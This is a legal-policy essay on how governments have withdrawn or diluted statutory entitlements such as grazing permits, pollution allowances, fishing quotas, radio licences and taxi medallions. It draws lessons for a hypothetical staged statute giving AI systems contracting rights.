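Unlike Bundy, nearly all ranchers pay their fees. His case shows how little a clear legal position can achieve. The government had cancelled his permit and had the statute and several court orders on its side, but it lacked an acceptable way to remove his cattle.

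### The rules in 2026

Policy has since moved in favour of permit holders. On 12 May 2026 the BLM proposed rewriting its grazing rules, the first overhaul since 1995. An attempt in 2006 had failed in court. Tobias and Olalde (2026), in *The rules for grazing on 155 million acres of public lands*, report that the proposal would increase the number of animals grazing and cut many of the stages at which the public can comment on permits. BLM employees told them it had some benefits, such as ecological reviews of mining and recreation as well as grazing. It was still a proposal in September, according to OPB's *Federal rangelands rules overhaul could cut out Oregonians from public input* (2026).

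Koshmrl reports that the same administration was cutting the staff who look after the range. More animals and fewer inspectors would make it harder to enforce permits or to gather good evidence for ending one.

Newer users of the land did worse. The BLM also repealed a 2024 rule that had let it lease land for restoration, less than two years after the rule took effect. Western Ag Network's *PLC Delivers Updated Grazing Regulations and Restores Multiple-Use Mandate* (2026) reports that the ranchers' lobby, the Public Lands Council, welcomed both steps. Harden's *New BLM Grazing Rules Eliminate Tribal Buffalo From Public Lands* (2026) reports that the proposed grazing rules would also exclude bison herds owned by Native American tribes, and that the tribes have asked for an exemption.

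An agency's grant alone does not make a grazing entitlement durable. The government easily dropped restoration leases, which had no established holders, no bank loans and no lobby to match the ranchers'. A state that regretted an AI entitlement could probably withdraw it as easily in the first year or two.

### Whether public land is a special case

In *Claiming While Complaining on the Federal Public Lands*, the property scholar Carol Rose accepts Huber's account of federal land but doubts that it applies to public property in general. Nobody has a durable private claim to the New Jersey Turnpike or the reading room of the Library of Congress. New York cleared out a small African-American community to build Central Park, and the urban renewal programmes of the 1950s and 1960s demolished many established neighbourhoods.

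She thinks federal land is different for four reasons. It covers roughly a third of the country, which makes it hard to police. Local users care intensely about it, while everyone else cares a little and lives far away. Its purposes are vague, since the agencies must serve many uses. And some westerners still distrust a distant government that owns so much land, a fear that goes back to English kings who used royal estates to avoid asking Parliament for taxes.

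Rose's examples of easy removal offer limited reassurance, because the residents' lack of political power may have mattered more than the type of property they held. The people removed from Central Park and the renewal districts were often poor, many were Black, and their city governments paid them little attention. Some held ordinary title and still lost their homes.

She also sees in Huber's examples a more general pattern, that people who do well under one set of rules usually won't accept another unless they receive something. When the federal government limited sulphur dioxide pollution, for example, it gave the new permits to existing polluters instead of auctioning them all. She therefore advises care with entitlements when the programme is large, hard to monitor and vague in purpose, and the holders are much better organised than the public.

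Klass, another property scholar, focuses more on how permit holders see themselves. Under the doctrine of adverse possession, someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner. One justification is that people grow attached to what they use. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a thing long enjoyed "takes root in your being", however you came by it. The doctrine does not apply to federal land, and it would not cover permit holders anyway because they have permission to be there, but Klass argues that they grow attached to the land regardless. A family that has worked the same range for a century may feel closer to it than a federal manager who moves on after a few years.

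On Klass's account, the BLM's long delay made matters worse. Bundy paid his fees for years without protest, and resisted when the agency began to tell him when he could graze his cattle. The next twenty years made his claim feel stronger and the eventual round-up look more extreme. The argument explains the anger on both sides of that dispute better than it explains the thousands of permit renewals that angered nobody. Loans, ranch prices and staffing are enough to explain those.

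### Predictions for an AI entitlement

The scholars would expect different results from a staged grant to AI systems. Huber cautioned against new claims to federal land for solar and wind power because the holders might stay after they were no longer wanted. He would presumably have the same concern about stage 1 of the model statute, and expect its first registered agents to keep their position through every later reform.

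On Rose's account, the outcome depends on the programme's design. A few hundred agents on a public register, with digital keys, a $10,000 limit and one stated purpose, would be easier to police than grazing in the Nevada desert. If most large firms sold through such agents, the programme would be large and its users far better organised than the public.

Klass's account implies that a no-property clause will do little to stop holders from feeling wronged, because their attachment comes from use, not the wording of the grant. Officials would do better to enforce limits from the first month, so that nobody gets used to ignoring them. Nobody knows whether an AI system could become attached to its entitlements in this way, but the people around it certainly could. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers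 within days. OpenAI owned the model and could withdraw it at any time, but did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

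## Pollution allowances, fishing quotas and radio licences

Ranchers cannot legally sell grazing permits. Other federal entitlements, such as sulphur dioxide allowances, shares in a fishery's catch and radio licences, sell for billions of dollars, although Congress has declared that they are not property either. The government has cancelled, blocked or devalued entitlements of all three kinds, and courts have generally let it do so without compensating holders. Holders have had more success with other arguments, such as that they were entitled to a hearing or that bankruptcy law protected them.

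### Three no-property clauses

Congress created sulphur dioxide allowances in 1990 to reduce acid rain. An allowance lets a power plant emit one ton of the gas, and most plants received theirs free. Plants that could cut emissions cheaply could sell spare allowances to plants that could not. Under the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, an allowance is a "limited authorization" that "does not constitute a property right", and the United States may terminate or limit it. An allowance resembles property in most other ways. Holders may save allowances for later years or sell them before the government has issued them, and the owner of a plant that shuts down keeps receiving its yearly allocation.

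Fishing regulators set a total catch for each season, and a quota share usually entitles its holder to a fixed percentage of it. The U.S. Code calls such shares limited access privileges, and its clause on them is the most thorough of the three. Regulators may revoke, limit or modify a share at any time in accordance with the fisheries statute. The holder has no right to compensation if they do, and no right to any fish "before the fish is harvested". But a share's permit lasts up to ten years, and regulators must renew it unless they have revoked or changed it. They must also offer a hearing before revoking it for misconduct.

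The radio clause is older. In 1926 an Illinois judge protected a Chicago station's frequency against a newcomer because the station had used it first, and Congress feared that broadcasters would come to own the airwaves. Under the U.S. Code's *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2020), a licence allows the use of channels "but not the ownership thereof" and creates no right beyond its terms. Another section requires applicants to waive any claim against the government's regulatory power based on their previous use of a frequency.

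| | Sulphur dioxide allowance | Fishing quota share | Radio licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Issued for a given year, usable later | Permit of up to ten years, normally renewed | Up to eight years for broadcasters, renewable |
| **Sale** | Allowed | Allowed under each fishery's rules | Allowed with the regulator's approval |
| **Clause rules out compensation expressly** | No | Yes | No |
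| **Who may cut it back** | "The United States" | Fishing regulators | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) |

### From $1,600 to 56 cents

For most of the programme's first decade, a sulphur dioxide allowance cost roughly $100 to $200, much less than many people had expected. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) attribute much of the programme's low cost to earlier railway deregulation, which had made low-sulphur coal from the West cheaper to ship.

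In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule requiring plants in much of the eastern United States to cut their emissions further. They would have to hand in two allowances per ton from 2010 and almost three from 2015. Allowances dated before 2010 would still cover a full ton, so they became worth saving. Hurricane Katrina also pushed up the price of natural gas, so utilities burned more coal. By December 2005 an allowance cost about $1,600. A year later the price was below $500, as natural gas became cheaper and plants installed equipment to clean their smoke.

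A federal appeals court struck down the rule in *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008). EPA had argued that the no-property clause let it reduce the value of allowances. The court said that the clause preserves any power the United States has to limit allowances but gives none to EPA, and that no other statute gave EPA that power. The price of allowances fell steeply again.

The court later let the rule stay in force until EPA could write another. In 2011 EPA announced a replacement that accepted only new allowances. Plants still needed the old ones to comply with the original national limit of about 8.9 million tons, but by 2012 they emitted only about 3.3 million tons a year, so hardly any plant had to buy more. At EPA's auction in March 2012, the old allowances sold for 56 cents, down from a peak of about $1,600.

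Schmalensee and Stavins blame the collapse on court decisions and the regulatory responses to them, and conclude that "what the government gives, the government can take away". The government did take away almost all of the old allowances' value, but EPA left them legally valid throughout, so holders had no cancellation to challenge as a taking.

Suppose a statute granted AI entitlements in stages and reserved to "the state" the power to limit them. Under the reasoning in *North Carolina v. EPA*, the official who ran the register would need separate authority to cut the stage 1 contract cap from $10,000 to $1,000. A legislature that wants officials to act quickly has to give them that power expressly, and should also decide how far they may limit entitlements without another vote.

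### The ship that lost its permits

In the mid-1990s the American Pelagic Fishing Company spent about $40 million buying and refitting the *Atlantic Star*, a 369-foot factory trawler, to catch mackerel and herring off the Atlantic coast. Federal officials gave the company the permits it needed. Other fishermen and environmental groups feared that such a large ship would exhaust the stocks, and in late 1997 Congress used a provision in a spending bill to cancel the permits and bar ships of that size and power from the fishery. In practice the provision affected only the *Atlantic Star*.

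The company sued for compensation and at first won about $37 million. The trial judge accepted that the permits were not property, but reasoned that Congress had taken away the use for which the company had bought its ship. The Federal Circuit reversed the award in *American Pelagic Fishing Co. v. United States* (2004), holding that owning a ship does not include a right to fish in federal waters. Congress had claimed control of the fish up to 200 miles from the coast in the 1970s, so anyone who bought a trawler after that needed permission to use it there.

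A court could give the same answer to a company that ran registered AI agents on its own servers. If the state ended the registrations, the company would still own the servers, and the court could hold that owning a server has never included a right to have software make contracts in its own name. The servers would at least have other uses, whereas the *Atlantic Star* could fish elsewhere but had been fitted out for one job.

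The court did not regard the company's permits as property, partly because the company could not sell them or use them to keep other ships out. Farmers, by contrast, bought and leased peanut quota from each other. The quota, part of a farm programme dating from the Depression, let its owner sell a certain weight of peanuts at a supported price. Congress abolished it in 2002 and paid the owners 55 cents a pound over five years. They sued for more. In *Members of the Peanut Quota Holders Association v. United States* (2005), the Federal Circuit agreed that the quota was property, because its owners could transfer it and exclude others from its benefits. They still lost, because the quota's value came entirely from a government programme that Congress had never promised to continue.

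That ruling goes further than *American Pelagic*. If an entitlement lasts only as long as the programme behind it, a government may be able to end it without compensation whether or not the law calls it property. The no-property clause then matters mainly if a judge rejects that reasoning. In *Fishermen's Finest, Inc. v. United States* (2023), the same court relied on the fishing clause when it rejected a claim that new rules had taken the value of an Alaskan fishing company's permits and quota.

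Regulators seldom need to revoke a quota share because they can reduce the catch it allows. In October 2022 Alaska closed the Bering Sea snow crab fishery for the first time, after the crab population collapsed. Quota holders kept their shares but could catch no snow crab while the fishery was closed. They had no claim to compensation, although the federal government later approved about $190 million in disaster relief for the region's crab fisheries.

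### Ligado and the Defense Department

A takings suit over radio spectrum may show whether a no-property clause protects every part of the government or only the regulator that issued the licence. The satellite company Ligado Networks wanted to run a ground network on frequencies close to those of the Global Positioning System (GPS). The Defense Department and others objected for years that it would interfere with GPS receivers. In April 2020 the FCC authorised the network anyway, on conditions that included cooperating with affected federal agencies. Congress then made Ligado's plans even more dependent on the Defense Department.

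Ligado never launched the network. In October 2023 it sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government. It alleged that the Defense Department was using the licensed frequencies itself and that several agencies had refused to cooperate. At first it put its losses at about $39 billion.

Ligado's main difficulty was *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), in which the Supreme Court wrote that a licence gives nobody "anything in the nature of a property right". Ligado argued that this applies only against the FCC, and that a licence the FCC can end may still be property against everyone else. Similarly, a tenant whose landlord can evict her at a month's notice may still keep strangers out. USTelecom, a trade association, supported Ligado's argument.

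In November 2024 the trial judge accepted the argument against the Defense Department but rejected Ligado's claim that Congress had taken its property by passing the later law. He reasoned that if the FCC could end a licence without owing compensation, Congress could too.

On appeal, Taranto (2026), in *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States*, wrote for a Federal Circuit panel that declined to decide whether the licence was property. The panel agreed that the trial court could hear the case and that the alleged conduct fell within the agencies' duties, as a takings claim requires. It sent the main question back because both sides had argued it too generally. The opinion sets no precedent, but the issues it raises are a useful guide to how a court would analyse any new entitlement:

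- **Exclusion.** Ligado repeatedly called its licence exclusive, but the FCC's order never describes the company as an exclusive user. The licensing section covers any "person", which does not include the federal government, and the official frequency table lists the band as shared between federal and private users.
- **Conditions.** Ligado could not start until it had met conditions that depended partly on other agencies' cooperation. Any right to operate might not have vested before then.
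- **Expectations.** The FCC normally takes a licensee's record into account at renewal, and companies invest on that basis. Taranto left open whether a regular practice of this kind can create property beyond what the licence promises.

Taranto also asked how far the Supreme Court's ruling on grazing permits in *Fuller* should guide the result, since the two clauses have similar wording.

Ligado said it had won on the points the court decided, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Circuit Sends Spectrum Property Rights Case Back for More Briefing*. In September it filed a new complaint and raised its damages claim to $50 billion, according to Neenan's *Ligado Now Claiming $50 Billion in Damages By Defense Department* (2026). On 28 October the Justice Department asked the trial court to dismiss the case, arguing that a licence carries no property rights and the government therefore owes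 nothing for occupying a licensee's airwaves, according to Neenan's *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case* (2026).

If the Defense Department can occupy a frequency without paying, it can make a licence worthless without following the procedures Congress set for revoking or changing one. But Congress also authorised the President to assign frequencies to federal agencies, so Ligado may never have had a right to exclusive use of its part of the spectrum. The government's position looks stronger on the statute, though Ligado's looks fairer, especially if the FCC was the only place the agencies could object and they lost there.

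The trial judge's ruling on Congress, which Ligado unsuccessfully asked the Federal Circuit to review, could help a legislature that ended AI contracting, but it could help other public bodies less. If a police force wiped a registered AI agent's servers, or a state bank regulator froze its account, the agent's custodian might argue that the no-property clause protected only the legislature and the register.

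### How bankruptcy law saved NextWave

NextWave, another radio licensee, kept its licences without proving that they were property. In 1996 it won 63 mobile phone licences for about $4.7 billion at an FCC auction reserved for smaller businesses. It paid roughly a tenth up front and owed the FCC the rest in instalments. Licence prices then fell, the company could not raise the money, and in 1998 it filed for bankruptcy.

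The FCC declared that the licences were cancelled automatically when NextWave missed a payment. In early 2001 it auctioned the frequencies again, and buyers bid almost $16 billion. But federal bankruptcy law forbids a government body to revoke a licence solely because a bankrupt holder has not paid a debt that the bankruptcy could wipe out. The FCC argued that it had good regulatory reasons for insisting on payment. In *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the company. Justice Scalia reasoned that the FCC's motive didn't matter, because it would not have cancelled the licences if NextWave had paid.

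An appeals court had earlier held in the same dispute that a licence does not convey a property right, but the Supreme Court's decision did not depend on that question. Taranto notes in a footnote that a licence may count as property for bankruptcy or tax purposes even if the government does not have to pay compensation for taking it.

The FCC lost control of frequencies that buyers had valued at $16 billion, despite a clear no-property clause, because of a general law written with other licences in mind. It had become the company's creditor by selling it licences on instalments. A state that charged AI companies for registration could avoid that problem by collecting the whole fee in advance. An A-corp could use the bankruptcy rule because companies can file for bankruptcy, but an AI that owned property by itself probably could not, unless Congress changed the definition of a debtor.

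### What a legislature can define away

The constitutional argument for the clauses starts from *Roth*, which holds that property comes from existing rules, usually a statute or the common law, and not from the Constitution itself. If the statute that creates an entitlement also declares that it is not property, the Takings Clause seems to have nothing to protect. The government adds that it did not have to create the entitlement, and that every buyer could read the clause first.

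The Court applied similar reasoning in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give EPA research data to register their products, and EPA could use the data when it considered rivals' applications. The Court held that Monsanto had no claim for data submitted after Congress announced these terms in 1978, because the company knew the terms when it chose to register. It could have a claim for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised more protection. A state should therefore put a no-property clause in its first AI statute. If it added one in stage 2, agents registered in stage 1 could argue that they had relied on the earlier terms.

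*Loudermill* limits what such a clause can achieve. Ohio law allowed Cleveland's school board to dismiss James Loudermill, a security guard, only for cause. The board dismissed him for not disclosing a felony conviction on his job application, without first giving him a chance to respond. It argued that he had to accept the dismissal procedure because the same law that gave him job security also set that procedure. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, although Ohio had been free not to make the job secure.

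Quota shares illustrate the difference between a right to a hearing and a right to money. In *Foss v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (1998), a fisherman had applied too late for Alaskan quota. The appeals court for the western states held that he had a property interest for due process purposes, because the regulations required officials to issue quota to anyone who met the criteria, but he lost because the procedure had been fair. The same kind of entitlement may thus count as property when officials decide an individual case but not when the government abolishes it for everyone. If officials could remove an AI agent from the register only for fraud or unpaid debts, they would probably still have to hold a hearing, even with a no-property clause.

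*Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023) concerns traditional property. Geraldine Tyler owed about $15,000 in property taxes, interest and penalties on her flat in Minneapolis. The county sold it for $40,000 and kept everything, as Minnesota law allowed. The Supreme Court held unanimously that she had a claim to the other $25,000. A state cannot avoid compensation by passing a law that denies a long-recognised property interest exists. The principle that a creditor may take only what it is owed goes back to Magna Carta, and Minnesota itself followed it when private lenders foreclosed.

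*Tyler* does not protect a power that did not exist until a statute created it. Nobody in 1215 or in 2020 had a recognised right to have an AI make contracts on its own behalf, so a state that withdrew this right would not be redefining a traditional one. There is also no traditional right to emit sulphur dioxide or broadcast on a particular frequency. The case is much more relevant to money and equipment that an AI has already earned and to debts owed to it, because those are old forms of property.

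The fishing clause makes the same distinction. Congress disclaimed any right in fish before they are caught, and a fisherman who loses his quota keeps the fish he has already caught. A clause on AI entitlements could likewise disclaim any right to future capacity while leaving accumulated holdings alone.

A bolder legislature might declare from the start that everything an AI acquires belongs to it only until the state decides otherwise. The state would argue that AI ownership is new, so there is no traditional right to protect. *Webb's Fabulous Pharmacies, Inc. v. Beckwith* (1980) suggests that this could fail. A Florida county kept over $100,000 in interest on private money deposited with a court, because a state law treated the interest as public. The Supreme Court held that a state could not turn private money into public money just by relabelling it. However, the people in that case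 clearly owned the deposit before the state became involved. An AI would receive its first dollar under the same statute that made its ownership conditional, and no court has decided a case like that.

### What the clauses cost

The clauses have not prevented valuable markets from developing. Power companies paid up to $1,600 for an allowance that the government had expressly said was not property. Dish, a satellite television and mobile company, sold $40 billion worth of spectrum licences to AT&T and SpaceX, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*. Buyers seem to care more about how officials have treated earlier holders than about the statute's wording, though they may still pay less than they would for secure property.

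Suppose a quota share brings in $100 a year and investors want a 5% return. They would pay $2,000 ($100 / 0.05) if they expected it to last forever, but only about $1,430 ($100 / 0.07) if they thought there was a 2% chance each year that the government would cancel it without compensation. A believable promise to pay $2,000 on cancellation would therefore be worth about $570 to them. A government that auctions quota without such a promise gets less at the start in return for the power to cancel without compensation later, and on average it neither gains nor loses. If it gives quota away, as governments usually have, it gives up no revenue for that power.

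Some evidence suggests that buyers do apply such a discount. The economists Corbett Grainger and Christopher Costello compared fishing quota in New Zealand, where the law treats it much like ordinary property, with quota in Canada and the United States. They found that buyers paid less, relative to the yearly rent, where the right was less secure. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the American clause, because the countries' fisheries differ in other ways, including how well scientists can predict the catch.

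Lenders have found ways to lend against these entitlements. Congress barred ineligible foreigners from acquiring fishing quota even to recover a loan, which implies that it expected banks to accept quota as security. A federal programme lends small operators money to buy Alaskan halibut and sablefish quota, even though the government says that nobody owns it. Radio companies cannot pledge a licence itself in the usual way, but the FCC lets lenders take a claim on the proceeds if the company sells it. Ligado had borrowed billions of dollars before it filed for bankruptcy in January 2025.

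When the government wants an entitlement back quickly, it often pays despite the clause. In 2017 television stations received about $10 billion for giving up or moving channels that the FCC wanted to sell to mobile phone companies. In 2020 the FCC offered satellite operators up to $9.7 billion, paid by the companies that bought the band, to clear another band early. Holders could have fought a compulsory change in court for years, and the auctions raised far more than the payments. Auctions may not cover the payments for AI entitlements, because a state that closed its register would have nothing to sell and would have to use taxpayers' money.

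A market in AI registrations would also show legislators how likely investors think withdrawal is. If a registration rented for $100 a year and sold for $1,000, and investors wanted a 5% return, the price would imply that they expected a 5% chance of losing it each year. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on how likely AIs think withdrawal is, and a price would be better evidence of this than a politician's assurance. But a court would be more likely to see a registration as property if its holder could sell it, and buyers would resist withdrawal as the buyers of ranches with grazing permits do.

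## Taxi medallions

Taxi licences, like the old sulphur dioxide allowances, lost almost all their value while remaining legally valid, because cities let other people carry passengers. Diluting an entitlement, unlike withdrawing it, leaves the holder free to do everything it did before, but others may now do the same thing or something close to it, so the entitlement earns less. American courts have refused to compensate taxi owners for dilution, even when owners lost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, but politicians have been more generous.

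### How a taxi licence came to cost $1 million

New York has limited the number of yellow taxis since the 1930s. Each one needs a medallion, a metal disc fixed to its bonnet, and only taxis with one may pick up people who hail them in the street. Owners may sell their medallions. The city had fewer than 12,000 medallions for decades and only about 13,600 in 2014, so the price rose as more people wanted taxis.

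The city auctioned the few new medallions it created, and so profited from a scarcity it controlled. The highest price at its June 2006 auction was $554,148, according to The New York Sun's *Taxi Medallions Fetch a Record $600,000 Each*. In November 2013 it sold 100 pairs for wheelchair-accessible taxis, one of them for $2.5 million. ABC11's *2 New York City taxi medallions fetch $2.5 million at auction* reports that the highest bid for such a pair in 2008 had been a little over $1.3 million, and that the city planned to sell some 2,000 more medallions.

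Most drivers had to borrow the money, with the medallion as security. *Distressed Drivers* (Jacobs, 2022) describes an owner called Alix, who wondered how he could ever repay such a large sum. Friends promised him that the medallion was a safe investment, and that he could sell it in fifteen or twenty years and retire. Many loans required little or no repayment of principal, and owners expected to refinance every few years, which they could do only while prices kept rising.

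Uber arrived in 2011. Its cars used a different licence, for vehicles booked in advance, and the city did not limit their number. The city had about 63,000 such vehicles in 2015 and more than 100,000 in 2018, when it stopped issuing most new licences.

Published prices at first understated the fall. Some banks financed the sale of medallions they had foreclosed on, which kept reported prices high (The Motley Fool, 2015). Hedge funds were among the bidders by the time of the auctions described in *The new normal for taxi medallion prices* (Flamm, 2018). The market has since recovered slightly, according to *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (AutoMarketplace, 2025).

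| Date | Price of one medallion | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | $554,148 | Highest price at a city auction |
| November 2013 | $1,250,000 | Half of the most expensive pair at a city auction |
| December 2015 | $325,545 | Foreclosure |
| January 2018 | $175,000 to $199,000 | Auction by a lender |
| October 2024 | About $90,000 | Market price |
| October 2025 | About $115,000 | Market price |

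### Why courts refused compensation

Minneapolis sold transferable taxi licences for about $500, and holders resold them for as much as $25,000. In 2006 officials offered the city council a choice between keeping the cap on the number of licences, which would preserve much of that value, and adding 45 licences a year until 2010, when the cap would end. They said that lifting the cap would probably make the existing licences worthless. The council chose to lift it, hoping for better service and more taxis that could take wheelchairs.

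A group that held about 75 licences sued the city and lost in *Minneapolis Taxi Owners v. City of Minneapolis* (2009). The city did not dispute that it had destroyed the licences' resale value. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that whatever property the owners had in a licence did not extend to a market value that came from keeping others out. They could still run taxis and sell their licences, and the old ordinance had let the council issue more licences for any reason it thought relevant.

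The owners relied on the ruling that peanut quota was property. The court answered that new peanut quotas did not dilute existing ones, which guaranteed a minimum price, whereas each new taxi licence had always reduced the value of the others. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2010, according to the Institute for Justice (2010), a law firm that campaigns for economic liberty and opposed the owners.

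Only medallion owners could run taxis in Chicago, but Uber worked there without any regulation until 2014. The city then wrote looser rules for Uber than for taxis and let it set its own fares. Taxi companies sued, as did their lenders and insurers. Judge Richard Posner rejected all their claims in *Illinois Transportation Trade Association v. City of Chicago* (2016), writing that property "does not include a right to be free from competition". A medallion does not let its owner keep out buses, bicycles or Uber, just as a coffee shop licence does not let its owner stop a tea shop from opening. Chicago had also reserved the right to issue more medallions, and the companies did not challenge that right.

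The owners also lost a companion case, *Joe Sanfelippo Cabs, Inc. v. City of Milwaukee*, even though the newcomers there included ordinary taxi companies, their most direct competitors.

The Chicago companies also complained that Uber had easier rules. Posner replied that most cities make people license dogs but not cats, and that a passenger who flags down a stranger needs more protection than one who has signed up with a company. The property scholar Wyman (2017), in *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber*, thinks regulators should set standards for both services together because they are substitutes. The fall in medallion prices suggests she is right that they are substitutes, since passengers did switch. But Posner had to decide only whether the difference in rules was arbitrary, and therefore unconstitutional, not whether it was wise.

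His opinion is less clear on what would happen if a city took the medallions back. Early on, he says the takings claim would have had merit if Chicago had confiscated them. Near the end, he quotes an earlier ruling that a legislature may eliminate an entitlement it created, because otherwise statutes would be "ratchets" that nobody could undo without paying the people who benefit. That ruling concerned public officials who lost their jobs when a statute changed, and those jobs, unlike medallions, could not be bought or sold.

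An Illinois appeals court had already treated taxi licences differently in *Boonstra v. City of Chicago* (1991). It held that Chicago had taken property without compensation by banning all transfers of the licences, because the city had in effect created a public market in them. The Eighth Circuit refused to follow *Boonstra* to the extent that it protected value created by regulation. A state that let people trade AI registrations and later banned the trade might still face a court that agreed with *Boonstra*.

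### The argument that the city sold scarcity

The owners' case is much stronger for medallions that a city auctioned than for the $500 licences in Minneapolis. Someone who paid New York $1 million was buying a place in a closed market, and the city also decided how closed that market would be. A cheap licence for booked cars would have been enough just to drive passengers around. In *The Perils of Regulatory Property in Land Use Regulation*, the law professor Eagle calls an asset like the medallion "regulatory property", meaning a right that is valuable because the government bars competitors.

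New York City made more than $800 million between 2002 and 2014 from medallion auctions and from taxes on private sales, and its advertising compared medallions favourably with the stock market. In 2020 the state's attorney general accused the city of misleading buyers and demanded $810 million for them, but no court awarded the money.

Robert Thomas, a lawyer on the property owners' side, argues that judges spend too long on whether a medallion counts as property for the Takings Clause. He would ask what the owner expected when she acquired it, and weigh that with the other factors in *Penn Central*, the usual test for regulatory takings. Under this approach a court would consider a 2013 bidder's claim on its merits, but she might still lose. Booked cars were already competing with taxis with no cap on their number, the city had announced that it would sell thousands more medallions, and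 owners seldom win under *Penn Central*.

A contract claim would suit the facts better, but New York had made no contract to bear the cost of a change in the rules, as the regulators in *Winstar* had. Since *Charles River Bridge*, courts have refused to read such a promise into a public grant. The result follows established law, but the city kept the auction money, and a private seller could hardly do the same with a clear conscience.

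### Transferability and debt

Wyman's earlier study, *Problematic Private Property* (2013), treats medallions as an instrument of regulation, open to the same distorting influences as any other. Her research traces how they gradually came to be treated almost as property during the twentieth century, according to the Furman Center's *Katrina Wyman*, and she sees the development of property rights as a political process. On this view, medallions began as regulation, and people later came to own them.

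Much of the trouble came from owners' right to sell their medallions. If the city had lent each licence to a driver until retirement, Uber would still have cut drivers' incomes, but nobody would have owed $600,000 on one. Because owners could sell, buyers paid in advance for the profits they hoped to make from the cap on taxis, as buyers of ranches with grazing permits do. Sellers who left before 2014 kept their gains, as did the city. The losses fell on people who had bought late or borrowed more against a medallion they already owned, many of them immigrants who drove the taxi themselves.

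A ranch buyer who loses the permit still has land, but a medallion is useful only for operating a taxi. Owners in 2018 could keep working, and had to, because they owed as much as before. Several medallion owners and other professional drivers killed themselves that year. By then any politician would have found it difficult to describe the owners as monopolists, though the courts saw them roughly that way.

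Lenders suffered as well. Regulators closed Melrose, one of the largest credit unions that lent against medallions, in 2018. Marblegate, an investment firm, bought thousands of medallion loans in 2020 and became the owners' most important creditor.

### What New York paid

New York set up a first relief programme in 2021, which the drivers' union considered far too small. Drivers protested and went on hunger strike. On 3 November the mayor announced a supplement that combined a $30,000 grant with a guarantee on renegotiated loans (NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, 2022). The final deal with Marblegate came in 2022, under the next mayor, after more pressure from the union and members of Congress (New York Focus, *'I Don't See No Future'*, 2024).

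The lender cut each loan to $200,000, and a city grant then paid off $30,000 of that. The owner repaid the other $170,000 over at most 25 years, at 7.3% interest or less. This capped payments, which had averaged $2,200 a month, at $1,234 (City of New York, 2022). Some owners had owed as much as $750,000, according to a later City of New York release. If an owner defaulted, the lender could claim on a reserve of about $46 million.

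Lenders had good reasons to agree, since a $500,000 loan secured on a medallion worth $100,000 will probably never be repaid in full, and the city was offering cash and a guarantee on a smaller loan. The taxi commissioner testified that 2,034 owners had received over $471 million in debt relief by February 2025, about seven times the $65.7 million the city had spent on grants (citymeetings.nyc, *Overview and impact of the Taxi Medallion Owner Relief Program*, 2025). But 419 medallions were in default, and hundreds of drivers got no help because their lenders would not take part.

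The scheme relieved owners' debt but did not compensate them for their medallions. An owner with no loan received nothing, however much the medallion had cost. An owner who joined at the highest rate would pay about $370,000 over 25 years to keep a medallion that now sells for $115,000. Help seems to have depended mainly on owners' hardship and little on how much value their medallions had lost.

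### What Quebec paid

Quebec went further than any American city by abolishing its taxi owners' permits. The filing by the owners' lawyers, Trudel Johnston & Lespérance's *Demande d'autorisation d'appel* (2026), argues that the state created an asset, kept it scarce, and for decades let people sell, mortgage, rent and inherit it. A 2001 law confirmed these powers, partly to reassure the banks that lent on permits. Courts divided permits between divorcing couples. Nearly half the owners earned rent from their permits, and 27% only rented them out and did not drive.

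Before Uber began operating illegally in October 2014, the average taxi permit was worth about C$161,000, and all permits together were worth about C$1.2 billion. In 2016 the government legalised Uber's service through a pilot project. In October 2019 it passed a law that stopped all permit sales and abolished the permits a year later.

The government paid C$250 million in 2018 for part of the lost market value. Later programmes refunded what each owner had originally paid, without adjusting for inflation. According to the law firm Langlois' *Taxi-owner permits* (2026), the total had reached C$873 million by March 2026. That was roughly 72% of what the permits had been worth before Uber arrived.

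Refunding the purchase price protects people who borrowed heavily at the top of the market and denies a windfall to those who paid little. The owners' lawyers call it plainly unfair. People who had bought in the 1970s or 1980s received a fraction of what others got for the same permit, and they were often about to retire on it. The first holders of an AI entitlement that the state had given away would receive nothing under this method.

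Dama Metellus, a taxi owner, sued on behalf of the other owners and asked for another C$309 million, the permits' 2014 value less what the government had paid. In June 2024 Justice Silvana Conte ruled that the province had dispossessed the owners and had not paid them enough (Global News, 2024). She awarded nearly C$144 million plus interest. The award was less than half the claim largely because she valued the permits as of September 2016, when the government approved the pilot project. By then, two years of illegal competition had reduced their price. A government that tolerates competitors for a while before it abolishes an entitlement may therefore owe less compensation.

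The Quebec Court of Appeal reversed her decision on 25 March 2026 for three reasons, which Langlois summarises:

- the state regulated permits so closely that they were more like a privilege than property;
- owners could still run taxis, and had lost only a monopoly;
- the government had gained nothing from the abolition, and Quebec law requires some benefit to the public authority or the community before it counts as expropriation.

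The last of these reasons would not protect a state that emptied an AI's bank account, because the state would then have the money. The owners' lawyers object that the ruling also endangers patents, farm quotas and other assets that depend on statute. They also point out that the legislature could have barred further claims. The minister proposed such a clause the day before the law passed, then withdrew it. The docket in *Dama Metellus v. Attorney General of Quebec* (2026) shows that Metellus asked the Supreme Court of Canada on 25 May to hear the case. The application was still pending in September.

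### Diluting an AI entitlement

The toll bridge case suggested that a state could open the AI agents' market to rivals without paying for lost profits. After the Minneapolis and Chicago rulings, it could probably do so even if firms had borrowed to buy their places. For example, a state that registered only 500 agents in stage 1, and let the firms running them sell those places, could probably later register every agent that applied without compensating the firms that bought places.

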